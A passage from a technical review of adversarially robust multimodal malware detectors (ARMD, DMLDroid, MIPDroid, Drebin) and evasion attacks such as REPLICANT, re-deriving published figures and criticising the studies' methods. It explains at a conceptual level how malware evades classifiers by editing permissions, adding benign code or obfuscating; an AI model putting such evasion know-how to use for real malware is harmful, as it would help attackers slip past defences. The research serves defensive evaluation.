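More separate sources of evidence should help with the first problem. An app's manifest and its compiled code are different files, and the system calls that Chimera analyzes don't change when somebody adds code that never runs. But a fused network can still rely too heavily on one source, as the detector by Yumlembam and colleagues did with its graph.

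## ARMD: adding a second view of a Windows program

Howard and colleagues left attacks on Malformer to future work, but an earlier Windows detector, ARMD (Adversarially Robust Multiview Malware Defense), was designed mainly to resist attack. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Multi-view Representation Learning from Malware to Defend Against Adversarial Variants*. They listed 12 published attacks and found that eight worked only on a file's bytes, so they expected a detector that also reads the program's code to still recognise malware altered in this way.

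### Two inputs, an attention layer and a gate

ARMD takes two inputs, the file's raw bytes and what Hu and colleagues call "source code". Malware rarely comes with its original source code, so they presumably used code recovered by a disassembler or decompiler, though they don't explain this step. If so, the two views aren't fully separate. Adding bytes to the end of a file leaves the recovered code unchanged, but compressing the program changes both views, because a disassembler then finds mainly the routine that unpacks the rest.

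A separate network based on MalConv processes each view. ARMD places the two results end to end:

$$X = (\text{view}^{\text{code}}, \text{view}^{\text{binary}}).$$

An attention layer then calculates how much each part of $X$ should count:

$$Y = \sigma\big(f^{1\times1}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(X); \mathrm{MaxPool}(X)])\big).$$

AvgPool and MaxPool take averages and maximums of the values in $X$, $f^{1\times1}$ combines them using learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range 0 to 1. The calculation resembles the spatial attention in *CBAM* (2018), an image-recognition design that summarises each position in an image by its average and maximum.

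Before ARMD applies these attention weights, a highway layer adjusts them:

$$Z = \big(H(Y, W_H)\,T(Y, W_T) + Y\,C(Y)\big)\,X.$$

Here $H$ computes new weights, the transform gate $T$ sets how much of the new weights to use, and the carry gate $C$ sets how much of the old weights to keep. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) introduced this layer with $C = 1 - T$, which makes the result a blend of old and new. Suppose one part of the file has an attention weight of 0.8, $H$ computes a new weight of 0.1, and $T$ is 0.75. The blended weight is $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.275$, so that part counts about a third as much as before.

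Srivastava and colleagues originally designed the layer to make networks with dozens or hundreds of layers easier to train. Hu and colleagues expect its gate to filter out irrelevant parts of the input, leaving those an attack hasn't touched. But they describe training ARMD only on ordinary files, which can't teach the gate to recognize an attack.

### Results on unaltered files

Hu and colleagues collected 13,554 Windows system files and 20,299 malicious files from VirusTotal. They trained ARMD on 27,083 of these 33,853 files and kept the other 6,770 for validation. They compared ARMD with MalConv, with a "non-negative" version of MalConv that can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, and with ConvNet, the Avast network that Ponte and colleagues later tested as AvastConv.

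The false positive rates in this table follow from the accuracy, precision and detection rates that Hu and colleagues report.

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 87.9% | 82.8% | about 1.8% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 55.2% | 33.2% | about 1.2% |
| ConvNet | 73.7% | 66.4% | about 11.9% |
| ARMD | 97.1% | 98.9% | about 6.4% |

ARMD caught the most malware by far, but it also flagged more than three times as many harmless files as MalConv did. ARMD therefore had an advantage in the attack test, because a detector that flags files more readily is harder to evade.

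### The attack

Hu and colleagues adapted their attack from *Binary Black-Box Attacks Against Static Malware Detectors with Reinforcement Learning*, by Ebrahimi, Pacheco and colleagues. It works like the earlier reinforcement-learning attacks on MalConv, uses only the detector's verdicts, and can make ten kinds of change to a file, including compressing it. The test used 2,778 malicious files that were not in ARMD's training data. The table shows evasion rates.

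| Category | Files | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | ConvNet | ARMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 526 | 68.29% | 70.72% | 61.60% | 5.13% |
| Ransomware | 900 | 64.28% | 41.78% | 14.89% | 15.44% |
| Rootkit | 53 | 69.23% | 88.68% | 56.60% | 11.32% |
| Spyware | 640 | 80.00% | 36.93% | 27.23% | 7.51% |
| Virus | 659 | 85.71% | 96.21% | 67.83% | 10.02% |
| All | 2,778 | 73.84% | 59.96% | 39.94% | 10.30% |

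MalConv's overall evasion rate is about seven times ARMD's. For ransomware, the largest category, ARMD has no advantage over ConvNet, with 139 of the 900 files evading ARMD and 134 evading ConvNet. The rootkit figures are less reliable because there were so few files, and ARMD's 11.32% represents only six.

#### How much of the evasion came from the attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues define the evasion rate as

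$$\frac{|E \cap F|}{N},$$

where $E$ is the set of altered files that get past the detector, $F$ is the set that still work, and $N$ is the number of altered files. To decide which files still worked, they compared behaviour reports from VirusTotal before and after the changes. The formula doesn't exclude malware that the detector would have missed without any attack.

If Hu and colleagues used the same formula, the attack lowered ConvNet's detection rate much less than the 39.94% suggests. ConvNet missed about 34% of the unaltered malware in the first test, so its detection rate would have fallen only from 66% to 60%, compared with a fall from 99% to 90% for ARMD. The non-negative model missed 67% of the malware in the first test and 60% under attack, so there is no sign that the attack reduced its detection rate. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different malware,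 but they suggest that ARMD's lead over ConvNet came mostly from better detection of unaltered malware. They also suggest that MalConv, which fell from 83% to about 26%, was the only detector the attack clearly defeated.

MalConv's figure is also questionable. In the original study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the attack got only 44.01% of files past MalConv. That study's counts of botnet, ransomware, spyware and virus files match ARMD's exactly, so most of the malware was probably the same.

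MalConv's evasion rates also don't match the listed file counts. Its reported rate for rootkits is 69.23%, but 36 evasions out of 53 files would be 67.92%, and 37 would be 69.81%. The rates for botnets, ransomware and viruses don't match any whole number of files either. Hu and colleagues must have calculated these rates over a different set of files, which they don't describe. Even at 44%, though, MalConv's evasion rate would be more than four times ARMD's.

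### What the fusion layer contributed

Hu and colleagues attribute ARMD's robustness to its combination of attention and highway layers. They tested this by replacing the combination with four alternatives and repeating the attack. The false positive rates are again derived from their other figures.

| Fusion method | F1, unaltered files | False positive rate | Evasion, all files | Evasion, botnets |
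|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 98.35% | about 4.1% | 10.55% | 5.32% |
| Attention only | 98.37% | about 3.9% | 31.47% | 70.34% |
| Highway only | 98.37% | about 5.4% | 12.13% | 10.46% |
| Highway, then attention | 97.94% | about 3.4% | 13.54% | 10.27% |
| Attention, then highway (ARMD) | 97.87% | about 7.1% | 10.30% | 5.13% |

Concatenation, which joins the two views without attention or gates, did almost as well as ARMD's own method. The difference was 0.25 percentage points, or seven files (293 against 286). Retraining the same network could produce a difference this small. ARMD's detection rate on the unaltered files is 98.89% in one of the paper's tables and 99.30% in another.

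ARMD's method also flagged more harmless files than concatenation did. If Hu and colleagues had set both to the same false positive rate, concatenation might have performed better.

The version with attention alone did far worse, and 370 of the 874 files it missed were botnet malware. It missed as large a share of botnets as MalConv did, even though it had a second view of each program. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the attention layer, which they say can overfit by focusing on particular areas of the input and then fail when an attack changes those areas. Adding the highway layer corrected this problem, but leaving out the attention layer worked nearly as well.

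Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from adding the second view, but a poor fusion method could lose much of it. Doan and colleagues later found similarly large differences between fusion methods in an Android detector.

The experiment did not include a version of ARMD that reads only the recovered code. That version might have resisted the attack as well as the fused detector did, or better, as a detector using only permissions and intents did in the Android experiment by Yumlembam and colleagues.

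### Weak opponents

The comparison also depends on how good the single-view detectors were. Hu and colleagues say they trained ARMD on their own collection, but they don't say whether they trained the other three detectors on it. If they used existing copies, ARMD had the advantage of training on files from the same sources as the validation files.

The non-negative model was a weak baseline. Its accuracy of 55.2% was below the roughly 66% that a detector would have scored by flagging every file. The original version, which Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained on 2 million files in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did much better. It detected 88.8% of malware, compared with 97.2% for ordinary MalConv.

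The idea behind it is easiest to see in a simple classifier that flags a file when

$$w^\top x + b \ge 0,$$

where $x$ lists the file's features, $w$ their weights and $b$ is a negative constant. If no weight can be negative, adding a feature can never lower the score. A file counts as harmless unless it contains enough evidence of malice. The non-negative MalConv applies this rule to the features that the network learns.

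When Fleshman and colleagues attacked both models by adding an unused section to each file, 95.4% of files evaded ordinary MalConv and 0.6% evaded the non-negative version. In theory, no files should have evaded the non-negative version. Some did because the network had learned to treat the filler after the end of short files as slightly suspicious, and the added section replaced some of that filler.

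This protection covers only added content, and Fleshman and colleagues explicitly excluded packing, which includes compression. The attack on ARMD could compress files, which the non-negative design was not meant to withstand. The 59.96% evasion rate is therefore poor evidence against the design, also because the copy that Hu and colleagues tested missed so much malware even before the attack.

Results from a recent Android detector suggest that the approach can work without a large loss of ordinary detection. *More Is Never Less* presents MalSets, which keeps the strongest evidence of malice however much harmless content an attacker adds. None of the five types of attack tested got any malware past it, and it performed as well as the best existing detectors on unaltered apps. It too protects only against attacks that add content.

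ConvNet was also a weak detector. Ponte and colleagues later gave it one of the lowest robustness scores in their benchmark, well below MalConv's. Hu and colleagues found it harder to evade than MalConv, but this may be partly because it had a high false positive rate in their test.

Hu and colleagues didn't include the winner of that benchmark, boosted trees using EMBER features. The trees might not have changed the outcome much, since the original attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues got 51.67% of files past them, more than past MalConv. The attack can edit metadata that the trees depend on, such as section names.

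ARMD's harmless files all came from Windows itself, the narrow source that Raff and colleagues had warned about. A detector that had only learned to recognise Microsoft's files would still flag a malicious file after it was compressed or heavily edited, because the file would still look different from Microsoft's. Hu and colleagues didn't test harmless programs from other companies, so their results can't rule out that ARMD works this way.

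### An attack that didn't target both views

The attack was not designed to disguise both views together. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it affects both at once less strongly than one alone, and they say this is why ARMD withstood it. The 10.30% therefore measures how ARMD performs against an attacker who isn't specifically trying to fool its second view.

A stronger attack can defeat simple fusion even when it changes only one input. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that combine three inputs, including one that recognises actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. With concatenation, this system named the right verb for 59.0% of clips. A white-box attack on any one input cut this to 0.2% or less, even though the other two were intact. Concatenation's good result in ARMD's test may therefore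 be due more to a weak attack than to the robustness of concatenation.

Yang and colleagues trained an extra network on attacked examples to spot the input that disagreed with the others and exclude it. This restored accuracy under attack to between 46.5% and 48.5%, even when the attacker knew about the defence. A gate trained on attacked examples, which is closer to ARMD's design, reached only 21.3% to 35.9%. The exclusion method is meant for three or more inputs, because with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one the attacker changed.

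*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) reports the kind of test that ARMD lacks, but on network traffic instead of program files. The detectors look for encrypted connections between malware and its operators. One view is the size and timing of the data packets, and the other is the exchange that sets up the encryption. On unaltered traffic, the best combination had an F1 score of 0.878, compared with 0.856 for the best single view.

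They then replaced the features of malicious connections with values from harmless ones. When they did this to both views, every model's F1 score was below 0.711, the score a detector would get by flagging every connection. This feature-space attack assumes perfect imitation, so it overstates what a real attacker could do.

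## DMLDroid: three modalities and an attack on one of them

The attack on ARMD could change both of the detector's views at once. Doan and colleagues instead tested how well fusion works when an attacker disguises one modality and leaves the others intact. They compared five fusion methods in DMLDroid, an Android detector with three modalities, and altered only the apps' permissions and intents. All five versions caught more than 98% of the malware before the attack. Under attack, their detection rates ranged from 30% to 99.5%.

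### The three branches

DMLDroid classifies an app without running it. One branch records which of the collection's 10,590 permissions, intents and background services the app's manifest declares. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress columns that tend to vary together, reduces these yes-or-no entries to 966 numbers, and a small neural network reduces those to 128.

Another branch turns the app's compiled code into a picture. Many image detectors, including Malformer, colour the pixels by the values of consecutive bytes, so inserting a little code shifts all the pixels after it. DMLDroid gives each part of the file its own colour: red for the header, green for the identifiers and class definitions, and blue for the data. The picture should keep the file's overall layout even when the contents change. It measures only 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel represents about 500 bytes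 of a 2 MB file. A convolutional network condenses the picture to another 128 numbers.

The remaining branch starts from a graph of the app's API calls. Doan and colleagues kept the 30 API functions that best separated malicious from harmless apps in their data, plus five well-connected neighbours of each. A program follows each path through the reduced graph to its end before turning back, and lists the functions in the order it reaches them. DistilBERT, a compact language model, processes the list as it would a sentence and produces the last 128 numbers.

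Used alone, the permissions branch reached an accuracy of 96.8%, the image branch 94.7% and the API branch 87.5%. Judging by its precision and detection rate, the API branch flagged about 28% of harmless apps as malware. It also took 33 minutes to process the test set, while the other two took a few seconds each.

The apps came from CICMalDroid 2020, which Yumlembam and colleagues also used. The collection held 12,661 malicious and 4,030 harmless apps, and 30% of them served as the test set.

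### Five ways to fuse them

Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the 128-number summaries of the permissions, the image and the API calls. Each fusion method combines them into one vector $v$, and a linear layer maps $v$ to a score.

**Concatenation** places the summaries end to end:

$$v = [v_1; v_2; v_3].$$

Because the last layer is linear, the score is simply a sum of three contributions,

$$c_1^\top v_1 + c_2^\top v_2 + c_3^\top v_3 + b,$$

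where the network learns the weights $c_m$ and the constant $b$. Suppose that $b$ is 0, that a positive score means "malicious", and that the permissions contribute 4, the image 3 and the API calls 1. An attacker who pushes the permissions' contribution down to −5 lowers the total from 8 to −1. The app then passes, even though the other two branches still point to malware.

**Self-attention** uses the standard attention formula,

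$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

which compares a query $Q$ with a set of keys $K$ and uses the similarities to average the values $V$. Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. DMLDroid takes the query, key and value from the same summary, does this for each branch, and joins the results.

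However, each summary is a sequence of only one item, so its single weight always equals 1. As Doan and colleagues describe it, the method therefore only multiplies each summary by learned matrices and joins the results, which amounts to concatenation with an extra linear layer.

**Cross-attention** takes the query from one branch and the keys and values from the other two:

$$Q_1 = v_1, \qquad K_1 = V_1 = [v_2; v_3],$$

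and likewise for the other branches. If the two other summaries enter as separate items, the permissions can now determine how much to take from the image and how much from the API calls.

**Gating** gives each branch a gate between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

$$g_m = \sigma(w_m^\top v_m), \qquad v = g_1v_1 + g_2v_2 + g_3v_3.$$

**Dynamic weighting**, the method that Doan and colleagues recommend, also computes a score for each branch, but makes the branches compete for a total weight of 1:

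$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{w_m^\top v_m}}{\sum_n e^{w_n^\top v_n}}, \qquad v = W[\alpha_1v_1; \alpha_2v_2; \alpha_3v_3].$$

The network learns the vectors $w_m$ and the matrix $W$. In both gating and dynamic weighting, a branch's score depends only on its own summary, so neither method checks whether the permissions fit the code.

### An attack on the manifest

The attack followed MalGAN, an earlier method in which one neural network learns to produce feature lists that another classifies as harmless. It added or removed only permissions and intents that are common in harmless apps. The attacker knew what kind of features the permissions branch uses, saw only that branch's classifications, and trained the attack against a substitute model that imitated the branch. The attacker did not use the image or API branches, so the attack on each fused detector was a transfer attack.

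Doan and colleagues ran the altered apps in an emulator with Monkey, a tool that sends random taps and key presses, and compared their behaviour logs with those of the originals. More than 95% of the altered apps still worked. The check is incomplete because random taps may never trigger some of an app's harmful functions.

The table gives F1 scores and detection rates in per cent.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Detection before | Detection after |
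|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and intents | 97.88 | 8.71 | 97.89 | 4.65 |
| Image | 96.50 | 96.79 | 97.18 | 97.93 |
| API calls | 91.80 | 93.37 | 92.47 | 95.81 |
| Permissions and image, dynamic weighting | 99.04 | 1.85 | 98.95 | 0.94 |
| All three, concatenation | 98.50 | 76.51 | 98.58 | 62.99 |
| All three, self-attention | 98.49 | 45.51 | 98.97 | 29.85 |
| All three, cross-attention | 98.71 | 90.66 | 98.89 | 84.19 |
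| All three, gating | 98.31 | 93.07 | 98.13 | 88.41 |
| All three, dynamic weighting | 98.67 | 99.26 | 98.32 | 99.53 |

Under attack, accuracy was 26.8% for the permissions branch and 25.6% for the permissions-and-image pair with dynamic weighting. About 24% of the apps in the collection are harmless, and the attack did not alter them, so a detector that labeled every app harmless would be about 24% accurate without catching any malware. The accuracies under attack therefore don't mean that the detectors still caught a quarter of the malware.

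The exact counts can be worked out from the published rates, which imply that the attack test contained about 3,630 malicious and 1,209 harmless apps. The pair caught 34 of the malicious apps and passed 1,204 of the harmless ones, which gives

$$\frac{34 + 1{,}204}{3{,}630 + 1{,}209} \approx 25.6\%.$$

The F1 scores also make the detectors look better than they are, because three quarters of the test apps are malicious. A detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 86%. Under attack, the versions with concatenation and self-attention scored lower than that.

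Dynamic weighting had a false positive rate of about 3.1%, compared with roughly 5% for the other three-branch versions, so its good results didn't come simply from flagging more apps. Even 3.1% would be a problem in practice. If 10% of apps were malware, as in the mix McFadden and colleagues used, more than a fifth of the apps that DMLDroid flagged would be harmless.

The pair's result also shows that adding an intact modality doesn't always help. The image branch alone caught 97.9% of the altered malware, but combining it with the permissions branch caught less than the permissions branch did alone. Outside malware detection, Yang and colleagues had similarly found that a system with three inputs did not necessarily withstand an attack on one of them better than a system with a single input did.

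### Why the score went up

DMLDroid with dynamic weighting caught 98.3% of the original malware and 99.5% of the altered malware. An attack should lower the detection rate or, if it has no effect, leave it unchanged. The rise means either that the changes made the malware easier to detect or that the two tests used different malware.

The single-branch detectors help decide between these explanations. The attack didn't change the image or the API calls, so these two detectors should have had the same detection rates as before if they were tested on the same apps. But the rate rose from 97.2% to 97.9% for the image and from 92.5% to 95.8% for the API calls, so the two tests must have used different sets of malware.

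Detection most likely rose because Doan and colleagues left out the altered apps that failed the emulator check. The original test had about 3,800 malicious apps, roughly 170 more than the attack test, and that difference matches the share of apps that stopped working. DMLDroid missed about 64 malicious apps in the original test and 17 in the attack test. If 47 of the apps it missed in the original test were among the 170, their removal would explain the entire rise. The API branch's misses fell even more, from about 286 to 152, so it had probably missed most of the excluded apps in the original test.

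DMLDroid still did well. It caught 99.5% of the malware in the attack test, so the attack could have lowered its detection rate on those apps by at most half a percentage point. But the attack didn't make it better at catching malware, although the F1 scores could be read that way.

### Does dynamic weighting need a third modality?

With dynamic weighting, the detector missed 99% of the altered malware when it used permissions and the image, but 0.5% when it also used API calls. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the weights add up to 1. They think a two-branch detector therefore can't completely exclude the compromised branch, while a third branch lets the weights shift to two reliable sources.

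The formula doesn't support this explanation. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, whether there are two inputs or three, but it can come very close in both cases. If the permissions have a score of 0 and the image a score of 5, the permissions' weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^5} \approx 0.0067.$$

Adding the API calls, also with a score of 5, lowers it to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^5} \approx 0.0034.$$

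The permissions have almost no influence either way. A two-branch detector that shifted its weight to the image in this way could have caught nearly as much malware as the image branch alone.

Training is a more likely cause. Like ARMD's gate, the detectors learned their weights only from unaltered apps, on which permissions were the most accurate single source of evidence. Whether the weight on permissions falls under attack therefore depends on how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar input, which could vary between training runs.

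The other fusion methods also suggest that the result was partly due to chance. The next table gives F1 scores under attack for the detectors that use permissions.

| Fusion method | Permissions and image | Permissions and API calls | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 44.03 | 77.08 | 76.51 |
| Self-attention | 7.36 | 25.20 | 45.51 |
| Cross-attention | 30.36 | 42.90 | 90.66 |
| Gating | 55.34 | 89.20 | 93.07 |
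| Dynamic weighting | 1.85 | 13.61 | 99.26 |

Self-attention and concatenation are almost the same method here, yet their F1 scores differ by 31 points with three branches and by 52 points with permissions and API calls. The attention weights always equal 1, so they can't explain the gap. In a two-branch detector, cross-attention also has only one item to weigh, so it reduces to linear layers as well. Doan and colleagues would have had to train each version several times to separate the effect of the fusion method from variation between training runs.

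A third modality seems to help. All five methods did better with three branches than with only permissions and the image, and all but concatenation also did better than with only permissions and API calls. This fits a simpler explanation than the one about softmax, namely that two intact branches usually supply more evidence against the altered branch than one does.

#### False alarms that should not have changed

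The figures for two of the pairs with dynamic weighting are also inconsistent. The attack left the harmless apps unchanged, so a detector should flag the same ones in both tests. For 19 of the 23 detectors Doan and colleagues tested, the two false positive rates implied by their tables agree to within about 0.1 percentage points. But with dynamic weighting, the permissions-and-image pair flagged about 33 harmless apps in the ordinary test and only 5 in the attack test, and the number for permissions and API calls fell from about 70 to 13.

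A trained detector with a fixed threshold can't give different verdicts on the same unaltered apps. Doan and colleagues may have retrained these two pairs between the tests, changed the threshold, or made an error in the tables. The "before" and "after" figures for these pairs probably don't describe the same detector, so the contrast between two and three modalities is less certain. The figures for the full DMLDroid don't have this problem, since its false positive rate was about 3% in both tests.

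#### How dynamic the weights are

The formula gives every app its own weights, so the permissions' weight could fall when an app's permissions look unusual. But in the abstract on their laboratory's website, Doan and colleagues say that the method "assigns a single learnable weight per modality". If that means one fixed weight for all apps, the permissions' weight could not fall in response to an attack. The phrase may only be a loose description of the formula, which gives each modality a single weight for each app.

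Publishing the average weights for ordinary and altered apps would settle the question. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse which features made DMLDroid robust and that the improvement might come from peculiarities of the dataset.

### An attacker who targets the fused verdict

Yang and colleagues give a stricter definition of an attack on one modality. Let $f$ be the complete fused system, $x_i$ the input under attack, $x_{-i}$ the other inputs and $y$ the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change

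$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the system's error and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Only one input changes, but the attacker chooses the change by its effect on the verdict of the whole system.

The attack on DMLDroid instead measured success by the verdict of the permissions branch. This matters even if the attacker can change only the manifest. In the earlier example, the permissions contributed 4 to a total of 8. An attack on the permissions branch alone could stop once that contribution fell to −1, because the branch would then classify the app as harmless. The fused total would still be 3, so the fused detector would catch the app. An attacker who could see the fused verdict would know the attack had failed and keep searching for a change that brought the contribution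 below −4.

The attack transferred weakly to Chimera, even though Chimera reads permissions and intents and joins its branches by concatenation. Its F1 score fell from 95.0% to 93.7%, while that of the DMLDroid version with concatenation fell to 76.5%. Doan and colleagues blame Chimera's loss partly on concatenation, but such a small drop is weak evidence for that. Their copy of Chimera may also differ from the original, because no code was available and they rebuilt it from the published description, with different data.

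An attacker who knew about dynamic weighting could also try to influence the weights. The permissions' score comes from the permissions themselves, so altering them can raise their weight as well as lower it. If they had a score of 5 and the other two branches scored 0, the permissions would receive

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 2} \approx 98.7\%$$

of the total weight, and the two intact branches would share the remaining 1.3%. A gate can't take weight away from the other branches like this. Whether any realistic set of permissions could produce such a score is unknown, since Doan and colleagues didn't try this attack.

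According to the DMLDroid paper, dynamic weighting assumes at least two reliable modalities, and the paper leaves attacks on several modalities to future work. That assumption may be hard to defend, because the image and the API calls both come from the app's compiled code. Li, Cheng and colleagues had already fooled Android graph detectors by modifying working apps to include calls that never execute. Adding calls changes the compiled file and can change the call graph, so an attacker could affect two of DMLDroid's three branches with one kind of edit. This might not fool both branches, because the image is coarse and the API branch keeps only part of the graph. But the 99.5% detection rate was measured with both intact, so it doesn't show how well DMLDroid would detect apps altered this way.

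#### Learning to spot the altered input

Unlike dynamic weighting, the extra network that Yang and colleagues trained to exclude an altered input compares the inputs with one another. For a system with $k$ inputs, this "odd-one-out" network examines all the summaries together and produces $k + 1$ probabilities. One is the probability that no input has been altered, and each of the others is the probability that a particular input has been. The system then combines $k + 1$ fusion networks:

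$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i.$$

Here $o_i$ is a probability from the odd-one-out network. The first $k$ fusion networks $e_i$ each leave out one input, and the last uses them all. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability near 1 to input 1 having been altered, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion network that leaves out input 1.

During training, Yang and colleagues generate attacks against the complete system, including this defence. They keep the networks that summarise the inputs fixed and train only the fusion, which takes less computation than retraining everything. The method improved on earlier defences by 19.7–48.2% in recognising objects from camera and depth data, but by only 1.6–6.7% in judging sentiment from video, sound and text. It assumes that the attacker alters only one input, so it would need at least one other reliable source to cope with an attack on DMLDroid's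 compiled code.

### Obfuscation was a much easier test

Doan and colleagues also disguised the test apps with a standard obfuscation tool. They tried three kinds of change, separately and together: renaming classes and functions, rearranging the code and adding junk instructions, and encrypting text and other resources.

These changes mainly affected the image branch. Rearranging the code lowered its detection rate from 97.2% to 89.8%, while the permissions branch stayed close to 98% throughout. All five three-branch versions kept F1 scores between 98.4% and 99.3% in every scenario. These included the self-attention version, even though the attack on permissions cut its score to 45.5%, so good results under obfuscation did not predict how well the fusion would withstand that attack.

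Obfuscation hurt other multimodal detectors more than the attack did. Rearranging the code lowered the F1 score of the design by X. Li and colleagues from 98.7% to 83.9%, and Chimera's from 95.0% to 74.9%. The Li design doesn't read permissions, so the attack on them hardly affected it, leaving its F1 at 98.3%. Each test therefore favours detectors that don't depend on the part of the app it changes.

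### Keeping the modalities independent

DMLDroid's fusion methods differ in how they combine the summaries. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal fusion method for android malware detection*, also try to control what the summaries contain. They argue that when a detector learns all its modalities in a shared space, the summaries can become too similar and lose evidence that only one modality provides. This could make the detector less accurate and easier to fool.

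Their detector, MIPDroid, uses permissions, API calls and compiled code, much like DMLDroid. It first replaces the name of each permission with a description in ordinary language, which DistilBERT then reads. Fusion again uses dynamic weights, but training adds a penalty based on the cosine similarity between summaries,

$$\cos(v_m, v_n) = \frac{v_m \cdot v_n}{\|v_m\|\,\|v_n\|}.$$

This equals 1 when two summaries point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty is meant to keep the three modalities distinct.

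On 15,000 apps from 2016 to 2022, MIPDroid reached an accuracy of 97% and an F1 score of 92.28%, which was on average 4.13% better than recent multimodal detectors. The mix of apps can explain most of the gap between this F1 score and DMLDroid's 98.67%. MIPDroid's accuracy and F1 score together imply that only about a fifth of its apps were malicious, compared with three quarters in DMLDroid's test. If a fifth of the apps in DMLDroid's test had been malicious, its detection and false positive rates would have given an F1 score of about 93%.

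Liu and colleagues also report a considerably lower evasion rate under adversarial attack. The strength of this result as evidence for the independence penalty depends on whether the attack targeted MIPDroid itself and how many modalities it changed. A detector with dynamic weights might resist an attack on one modality without that penalty, as DMLDroid did.

Low cosine similarity is also a weak guarantee of independent evidence. If two summaries are $(a, 0)$ and $(0, a)$, with $a$ nonzero, their cosine similarity is 0, but they contain the same information, and a change to the app that alters $a$ would corrupt both. The penalty can stop the network from storing evidence from different modalities in the same way, but the evidence itself remains just as easy to alter.

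Complete independence between the modalities might not be desirable. The odd-one-out network of Yang and colleagues relies on information that the modalities share, such as code that sends text messages and a manifest that requests permission to do so. If the modalities had nothing in common, altered permissions could never contradict the code, and a detector could not detect the change.

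## Android detectors tested with working apps, and networks trained to resist

DMLDroid keeps an app's permissions, image and API calls in separate branches until the fusion step. Drebin, the most widely used set of Android features, combines the manifest and the code from the start in one long vector of yes-or-no entries. The DMLDroid test did not show how many altered apps still work, or whether a detector can learn to withstand an attacker who knows its defences. Many attacks and defences use Drebin's vector, so research on them may help answer both questions.

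### One vector for the manifest and the code

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracted eight sets of text strings from each app. Four list the hardware, permissions, components (such as screens and background services) and intents declared in the manifest. The other four come from the disassembled code: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses.

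Component names are useful because malware families reuse them. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of SearchService, a name that recurs in the DroidKungFu family.

Every string in the collection gets its own entry in the vector, which had about 545,000 entries in the original version. A linear support vector machine then learns a weight $w_s$ for each string $s$ and flags an app when

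$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s > t,$$

where the sum covers the strings that the app contains and $t$ is the threshold. Arp and colleagues reported that this simple sum caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. It also explains its own verdicts, since the strings with the highest weights are the reasons for the detection.

Suppose the permission to send text messages has a weight of 2, the call that sends them has a weight of 1.5, and the threshold is 1. An app with both features has a score of 3.5. If an attacker keeps both and adds six component names that are common in harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the app passes.

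The original Drebin detector adds up a weight for each string in an app, and a string's weight is the same whatever else the app contains, so an attacker who knows the weights can calculate what to add. Drebin also has no separate branch for each modality that it could ignore if that modality looked suspicious. DMLDroid's version with concatenation also added up contributions, but each came from a network that had condensed a whole modality, so the effect of one permission could depend on the other permissions.

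The vector contains one link between manifest and code, since an entry for a "used" permission requires both a request in the manifest and a matching call in the code. A protected call without a matching permission request can also be a warning sign, because the malware may be using an exploit to bypass Android's permission system.

Adding more kinds of evidence to such a list doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 12 Android detectors and found that weakly related features can dilute the useful ones and lower accuracy.

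### REPLICANT: evasion with only the verdict

REPLICANT, an attack that McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, adds code fragments from harmless apps to malware. A program learns by trial and error on a substitute detector which fragments to add and when to query the detector. It then applies this strategy to the target, where it sees only the verdict and can make only 20 queries per app.

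The test used 224,965 Google Play apps published from 2021 to 2024. McFadden and colleagues trained seven types of detector on each of three feature lists: Drebin, cut to its 10,000 most informative entries; APIGraph, which groups API functions that do similar things and has 11,912 entries; and RAMDA, which has 379.

The table shows evasion rates when the substitute had the same design and feature list as the target but was trained on different apps. APG, an older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, picks the fragments that lower the substitute's score most. The last column shows the rates for fragments chosen at random.

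| Detector | How it decides | REPLICANT | APG | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | weighted sum, as in the original Drebin | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| SecSVM | weighted sum with a limit on every weight | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | vote of decision trees | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | neural network | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | neural network that first compresses the features | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
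| HCC | neural network that learns which apps are alike | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |
| Average | | 96.6% | 77.7% | 62.6% |

REPLICANT needed an average of 3.6 queries per app. It got 90.2% of the malware past DRMD using the same set of fragments as APG, so APG's low rate against DRMD in the table came from a poor choice of fragments rather than DRMD's robustness.

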